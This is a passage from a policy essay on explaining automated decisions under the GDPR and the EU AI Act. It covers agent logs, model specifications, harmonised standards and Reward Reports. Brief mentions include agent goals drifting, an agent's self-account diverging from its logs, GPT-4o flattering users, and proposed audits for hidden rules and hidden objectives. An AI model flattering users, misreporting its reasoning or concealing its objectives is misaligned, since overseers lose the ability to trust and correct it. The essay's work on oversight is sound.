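The employer could say that a human made the decision by choosing ten people, so the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions don't apply. That would be accurate for Mr B, whose file the recruiter read and turned down, but it would be a strange description of Ms T's case, because no human looked at her application.

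It makes more sense to locate the decision about each applicant at the stage that rejected them. The SCHUFA ruling supports this because it treated an automated score as a decision when a third party drew strongly on it, and the recruiter relied on the filter completely. US credit rules similarly require lenders to give reasons from the stage at which the applicant failed. On this view, Ms T can demand an explanation of the filter under the GDPR. Mr B would have to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act, once it applies, and his explanation would have to include the recruiter's reasons.

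Earlier steps can matter even if they aren't decisions. If the agent had misread a date on Ms T's CV, the mistake would belong in the explanation because it would have affected how the filter used her data.

The AI Act offers little help with chains like this. Syed and colleagues note that none of its articles defines an agent or ties an obligation to the number of steps a system takes without human involvement. The July 2026 amendments mention agentic AI, apparently for the first time in binding EU law, but only as an example in a list of codes that define what notified bodies may assess. Syed and colleagues also find the Act's transparency rules easier to apply to a single decision than to hundreds of linked ones.

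### Provider, deployer and the company in between

Three companies contributed to Ms T's rejection. As Nannini and colleagues explain, the AI Act regulates the language model and the agent separately. The model's developer has the duties that apply to general-purpose models, including supplying technical documentation. The agent is a high-risk system because it screens job applicants. The vendor is its provider, and the employer is its deployer.

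The roles change if the employer instructs a general AI office assistant to screen CVs instead of using a vendor. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk becomes its provider. The employer would then have to document what the system is "designed to optimise for", although it wrote only the instruction and had no influence over the training reward. Nannini and colleagues advise companies that sell general agent platforms either to prohibit such uses in their contracts and block them in the software, or to design for the strictest rules that could foreseeably apply.

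Under the GDPR, Ms T doesn't have to work out which of the three companies caused the problem. Nannini and colleagues cite February 2026 guidance from Spain's data protection authority confirming that an agent's autonomy doesn't relieve the controller of responsibility. The employer must give her the explanation even if the vendor or the developer holds the necessary information.

In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace, because the provider can't show that the agent is still the system it assessed. A provider can assess a documented list of tools in advance, but an agent may also continue to learn after it goes into service, or build up a memory that gradually alters its behaviour. The authors wrote in April 2026, when they expected the high-risk rules to apply from August.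 For recruitment agents those rules now apply from December 2027, so providers have about a year to fix the problem.

An agent's goals can also drift, so an objective inferred from its behaviour in March may no longer describe the agent when it rejects someone in June.

### Records of what the agent did

Syed and colleagues expect compliance to depend more on reconstructing "inputs, tool calls, approvals, and outcomes" than on presenting the model's written reasoning. A tool call is an instruction the agent sends to other software, such as a search of an applicant database.

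This would work very well for Ms T. The log would contain her CV, the employer's instruction, the search for five years' unbroken experience, and the result, and it would show that no human approved the search. The employer could then write, "Our system required five years' experience without a break, and your longest unbroken period was four years." She would learn which of her data the system used and what rule it applied, and she could contest the rule. The employer wouldn't need to know the agent's goal or trust its account of itself.

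The log is much less helpful for someone eliminated at the scoring stage. It might show that the language model gave an applicant's CV a score of 61, when the lowest score on the shortlist was 64, but it wouldn't show why. The employer could submit altered versions of the CV to see what would have raised the score, but only if it could still run the same version of the agent. Nannini and colleagues argue that providers should keep regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and rules, which would make such tests more reliable.

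*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), based on a three-day workshop with 30 experts, raises further difficulties. Another company may control the logs that the employer needs. The logs can also become a form of surveillance, since a complete record of this recruitment round would hold the personal details of all 200 applicants. The paper suggests limiting access by role and disclosing only the relevant parts. It also stresses that logs and explanations do not amount to compliance unless someone with the authority to correct a mistake can understand them in time to do so.

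A complete log can also be too long to understand. Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, observe that ChatGPT's agent mode shows users more steps than they can review. They recommend labelling each step with the part of the system that performed it. They also recommend explaining how several agents reached a joint result, because people may mistake agreement between agents for independent confirmation. The Court of Justice has held that a detailed description of every step doesn't meet the GDPR's duty to explain, so the employer would have to select and summarise steps in any case.

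Records are still better evidence than the agent's own account, because they show what happened in the applicant's case and others can check them. The agent's account can help an investigator decide where to look. If that account is that Ms T lacked relevant experience but the log shows a search for unbroken employment, the employer should give her the reason in the log.

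## Could goal-level explanation become a regulatory standard?

Ms T's employer can answer her from its log. A regulator that supervises hundreds of employers or lenders also needs to compare them, for example to see which lenders are unusually cautious or which recruitment agents reject people with career breaks. This comparison would require companies to state their systems' goals in a common form that others could check. No law requires this yet, although developers of large AI models already have to document what their models optimise for.

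### What a standard would need

A standard has to define what the statement must contain. An assessor can't check a statement like "We weigh income against defaults." "A default counts as 4,500 euros" is more precise, but the figure becomes 5,250 if the assessor assumes that each refusal costs the lender 100 euros in future business. A ratio avoids this problem. Under either assumption, a default counts as 7.5 times what the lender gains by making a loan instead of refusing it.

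Two assessors should also reach the same result. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), part of an EU code for AI developers, defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code, techniques and conditions. An analyst who had to infer a single W from the decisions about Ms K and Mr L could defend either 4,000 or 6,000 euros. If the standard required the full range of values that fit those decisions, analysts who made the same assumptions would all report 3,000 to 6,000 euros.

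A standard would also have to include close cases in the test and score them separately. Suppose an assessor sets aside 1,000 of the lender's decisions and uses the stated objective to predict them. In 950 of them, the applicant's risk is at most 10 per cent or at least 20 per cent, so any W in the range predicts the result. In the other 50, the risk is between those figures, and the system approved 20 applicants and refused 30. If W were falsely stated as 6,000, the assessor would get the 20 approvals wrong. The predictions would still be right for 98 per cent of all the decisions, but for only 60 per cent of the close cases.

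An assessor can't tell whether a lender has described its goal truthfully just by checking that the description predicts its decisions. The 4,500 euros represents the lender's own losses from a default, but the lender might claim that the figure represents the harm to the borrower, and that it refuses people to protect them from debt. Both accounts predict the same decisions, so the assessor would need evidence of how the lender chose the figure, such as the minutes of the meeting that approved it.

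Finally, someone needs enough access to run the tests. In a company survey reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), xAI, which develops the Grok models, said it gave outside evaluators a version of the model without safety filters, in one case for more than five weeks, but capped their requests. The evaluators could publish their findings after xAI had reviewed and possibly redacted them. A regulator would need stronger terms, because these let the company under review limit the testing and change what the public reads.

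### Duties for general-purpose models

The language model behind Ms T's recruitment agent is a general-purpose model under the AI Act. The Act's *Annex XI* requires the model's developer to document, among other things, "what the model is designed to optimise for". Annex IV uses almost the same phrase for high-risk systems. The Annex XI duty applies only "as applicable", and the detail required depends on the model's size and risk.

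The code of practice published in July 2025 shows how little explanation might be enough. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) presents a documentation form as a convenient way to comply. In the form's sample answer, developers train a model to predict the next word and then refine it on human preferences to "align the model with human values and make it more useful". This would be true of almost any commercial chatbot, and it wouldn't tell an assessor what the human raters preferred or how much they valued caution compared with helpfulness.

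The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can request this information if it strictly needs it, and national authorities can ask for it through the Office. The vendor that built Ms T's recruitment agent doesn't receive it automatically but can request further information it needs to meet its own duties. The developer should normally reply within 14 days, subject to trade secret protection. The code only encourages developers to consider making their documentation public.

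The code's safety chapter requires more for models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most powerful ones. Developers that sign the code commit to giving the AI Office a specification of how they intend the model to operate. It must cover:

- the principles the model should follow
- how it should prioritise different principles and instructions
- the topics on which it should refuse instructions
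- the system prompt, which is the set of instructions the model receives before a user interacts with it

The second item comes closest to disclosing an objective, because it requires the developer to rank competing aims. Developers can't redact the specification unless national security laws require it. They have to publish a summary of the wider report only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the code doesn't require that summary to include the specification.

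*Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) proposes criteria for judging model specifications. A specification should include every intended behaviour that could significantly affect systemic risk, describe it in enough detail, and explain how the model should handle significant conflicts between principles. It should also include the system prompts for all of the developer's own products. Chan calculates that more than 800 pairs of principles in OpenAI's published specification could conflict, so covering every conflict would be a heavy burden.

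Chan also suggests a way to detect omissions without testing the model. If a developer advertises how well its model works autonomously, the developer presumably has intentions about that autonomy, and the AI Office could ask why the specification doesn't mention them. But two assessors could disagree about which omissions are "significant", and Chan's criteria don't include a scoring scale.

Even a perfect specification would not have explained Ms T's rejection. Chan thinks such a specification would generally exclude instructions written by other companies, such as the employer's request for the ten best applicants.

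artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that the code is voluntary and that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. But Chan notes that the Commission expects developers that don't follow the code to explain how their own measures comply, for instance by comparing them with the code. The code could therefore influence companies that never signed it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules by requesting information, gaining access to models or ordering recalls.

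### Publishing the specification

Some developers already publish specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. In a 2024 article for *Time*, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo called for leading developers to disclose the goals and rules they train their models to follow.

System prompts are less widely available. When Chan wrote in March 2026, xAI published prompts for several Grok products and Anthropic published them for its apps, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not. These prompts can affect how a model answers. In its prompt for the Grok 4 chat assistant, xAI instructed the model to take a non-partisan view when users pressed for a partisan answer, but it left that instruction out of its prompt for developers who build on the same model.

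A published specification lets outsiders compare a model's behaviour with what its developer intended. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after finding that the model flattered users, which was against OpenAI's specification. Anyone using the specification to explain the model's behaviour would first have to show that the model followed it.

### European and IEEE standards

European standards bodies are writing the technical standards that will support the AI Act. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the Commission requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the citation of EN 18286, on quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

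A transparency standard is also in preparation. In January 2026, one draft covered logging, transparency and human oversight, according to Nannini and colleagues. By May, the standards bodies had restricted that draft to logging, as the title page of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows. A separate draft, EN 18229-3, now covers transparency and human oversight. Serbia's standards institute (ISS) approved the national version of EN 18229-3 as a new project in March, according to its *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026).

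The stated scope of EN 18229-3 covers terminology, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector, but doesn't mention objectives. The standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it would affect what a vendor tells Ms K's lender more than what the lender tells her.

It may also be a poor fit for agents. The Future Society, a think tank, wrote in a report cited by Nannini and colleagues that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

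Outsiders have had trouble following the process. Most drafts were still confidential in early 2026. In November, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent, according to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). A European Ombudsman document describes a complaint from someone who had sought records of the affiliations of the experts involved. Those affiliations would matter if the committee considered a duty to disclose objectives, because companies subject to the duty might have helped to write it.

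IEEE 7001 is a voluntary international standard that the engineering association IEEE approved in 2021 to make the transparency of autonomous systems measurable. It sets levels from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users, the general public and accident investigators. For users, a system reaches level 3 if it can explain its latest action on request, and level 4 if it can also explain what it would do in a given situation.

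Two assessors should usually agree on whether a system has these functions. Checking that its explanations are true is harder, as the experiments with language models showed. A system could also reach these levels without anyone stating what it optimises for. But a separate scale for each group would suit goal-level explanation, since a regulator and an applicant need different things.

### Reward Reports

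The most detailed proposal for documenting objectives is the Reward Report. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed it as a document that designers and regulators could use to discuss a system's reward before deployment. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) developed a template covering the system's basic details, what it optimises, whom it affects, how it works, how the designers tested it, and how they will maintain it.

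Several of the questions would help someone assess Ms K's lender. Designers have to list the measures in the reward and any they monitor but left out, such as differences between demographic groups. They also report known cases of systems exploiting flaws in similar rewards. If they combined several aims into one reward, they have to explain how they chose the scaling. The lender would answer by giving W and the reason for choosing it, which could expose a false label.

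The report also includes a changelog, where designers record each change and what prompted it. They also specify events that will trigger a review, such as a safety measure crossing a threshold. An auditor could use the changelog to see that a lender had raised W from 2,500 to 4,500 in a particular month, and check whether refusals rose afterwards.

Gilbert and colleagues completed a report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022, with help from its designers. They also wrote reports for a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic controller. These examples show that the template can describe very different systems, at least when the designers cooperate or have published enough, but not whether two people would complete it the same way.

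Reward Reports have the same limitation as Annex XI, because they rely on designers to describe the objective they specified. Designers must report unexpected behaviour, but the template doesn't require anyone to infer the objective independently. Most of its questions also call for descriptive answers, which are good for discussion but hard to score.

| Starting point | What it covers | Can two assessors score it alike? | Who can check it |
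|---|---|---|---|
| Annex XI and the code's form | What the model is designed to optimise for | No scoring test | Authorities, on request |
| The code's model specification | Principles, priorities, refusals and system prompt | Partly, using Chan's criteria | AI Office |
| IEEE 7001 | Explanations for each group of people | Largely, because it defines levels | An assessor the company admits |
| Reward Reports | The reward, its scaling and changes to it | No scoring test | Whoever receives the report |

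### A possible requirement

A regulator could begin with systems that make one kind of decision, such as credit scoring. Each company would report the objective it specified and the range of objectives an analyst recovered from the system's decisions. It would also report how well each predicts close cases and where their predictions differ.

The table shows how two lenders might complete such a report. Both specified a W of 4,500 euros and earn 600 euros on a loan, but the second lender's system learned a cut-off of 17 per cent in training. Both reports use the same 50 close cases, 15 of which have a risk of 14 to 17 per cent.

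| Entry | Ms K's lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| Specified weight on a default | 7.5 times the earnings | 7.5 times the earnings |
| Recovered weight | 7.1 to 7.7 times | 5.6 to 5.9 times |
| Close cases predicted by the specified weight | 50 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Close cases predicted by the recovered range | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Where the weights disagree | Nowhere in the test | Applicants with a risk of 14 to 17 per cent |
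| Cut-off if earnings fall to 400 euros | 8.9 per cent | 17 per cent |

The second lender's documents accurately describe the objective it specified, but its system approves 15 people who would not qualify under that objective. A regulator who reads only the Annex IV documentation could easily miss this.

The last row shows that the second system has a fixed cut-off and doesn't weigh earnings against defaults. Its recovered weight is only a summary of its past decisions, so the lender shouldn't present that weight as the system's aim.

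The report would also need to cover the accuracy of the risk estimates, since decisions alone don't reveal it. A lender can compare its estimates with actual repayments only for applicants it approved, so it will never find out whether Ms K would have repaid.

For an agent like the one that rejected Ms T, the report could give the employer's instruction and the results of repeated tests, such as rejection rates with and without the career break. These rates are easier to reproduce than a sentence about what the agent "wanted". The vendor would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the agent, and perhaps more often if the agent had a memory. The code generally requires updated reports on the most capable models at least every six months, and the tests could follow the same timetable.

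### The person, the auditor and the public

The full report would be most useful to an auditor, who could compare it with the logs and run further tests. Ms K needs much less detail, but she should know how far any statement about W holds, much as Günther and colleagues propose for other explanations. The public could use a shorter version to compare companies.

| Recipient | What they receive | What they can do with it | What they still lack |
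|---|---|---|---|
| Ms K | Her data, risk, cut-off and a sentence about W | Contest the refusal | A way to verify the sentence |
| Auditor | The full report, logs and test access | Check the stated objective | The freedom to publish trade secrets |
| Public | Specified weight, recovered range and disagreements | Compare lenders | Reasons for any individual decision |

Publication could help Ms K more than a letter about W. If every lender published its ratio, she could find one with a W of 2,500, or about 4.2 times its earnings. That lender would accept risks of up to 24 per cent, so she could apply there instead of arguing with a lender that is free to be cautious.

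But lenders could read the same figures and copy one another, leaving Ms K with fewer choices. A regulator could publish broad bands instead of exact ratios, but her lender's 7.5 and the second lender's 5.9 might then fall into the same band.

### Arguments for and against

The best argument for a standard is that one statement of a system's goal can explain a policy that affects thousands of decisions. Gilbert and colleagues note that the same traffic predictions lead to different route suggestions depending on whether a system minimises travel time or fuel. Similarly, a social network that promotes posts likely to get long comments will have different effects from one that promotes posts likely to get many likes. An explanation of a single route or post would not show people that someone had chosen what the system optimises.

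Critics can reply that goals are easy to state. The sample answer in the code's form supports them, because a developer could copy most of it without revealing anything distinctive. To address this, a standard could require each statement to predict decisions. "We weigh income against defaults" would fail because it doesn't predict whether the lender would refuse Ms K.

The ambiguity of inferred objectives is a harder problem. For single decisions, analysts can agree on common assumptions and report a range. For connected decisions, such as the lender's starter loans, the standard would have to require tests under changed conditions or let the company report every objective that fits. Given the choice, most companies would probably report every objective, because that is cheaper and commits them to less.

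Companies would also claim secrecy. Under the GDPR, regulators and courts can already examine trade secrets without handing them to the applicant, and the AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential information in model documentation. Secrecy is therefore not a good reason to refuse disclosure to an auditor, but these rules don't settle how much the public should see, and a lender's exact ratio could have commercial value.

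The last objection, that individuals would still not know the reasons for the decisions made about them, is correct. The goal-level report would have to supplement individual explanations, and people would be worse off if legislators let it replace them.

### The most likely route

Goal-level explanation is most likely to become a standard through stricter documentation for regulators, because Annexes IV and XI already contain the words "designed to optimise for". The Commission could use guidance to ask for weights and the reasons behind them, and the AI Office could replace the vague sample answer with a more demanding one. Neither step would require a new right for individuals. Such guidance would probably cover only specified objectives at first, and recovered ones would come later as a tool for auditors.

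A harmonised transparency standard could include similar requirements, but its general scope makes a detailed test of objectives less likely. A legal right for individuals to receive a recovered objective is the least likely outcome, because providing one would be expensive and would not replace the explanations they are already owed.

Before making recovered objectives compulsory, regulators would need evidence that assessors can find them reliably. Researchers could build credit models with known weights, add hidden rules to some of them, such as automatic refusal of anyone in their first year at a job, and give the models to several independent teams. They could then measure how often the teams agreed, how often the teams' estimated ranges contained the true weight, and how many hidden rules the teams missed. Other developers could try to write misleading statements of a model's objective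 that pass the test.

Credit models are probably easier to audit than language models with hidden objectives, because they have fewer inputs and only one kind of output. But a regulator should see that demonstrated before relying on it.

A second trial could test whether the reports are useful. One group of inspectors would receive ordinary technical documentation, and another would receive the same documentation plus the goal-level report. Both groups would look for planted faults, such as a health-care system predicting spending instead of illness. If the second group found no more faults than the first, the requirement would not be worth imposing, however accurate the reports were.
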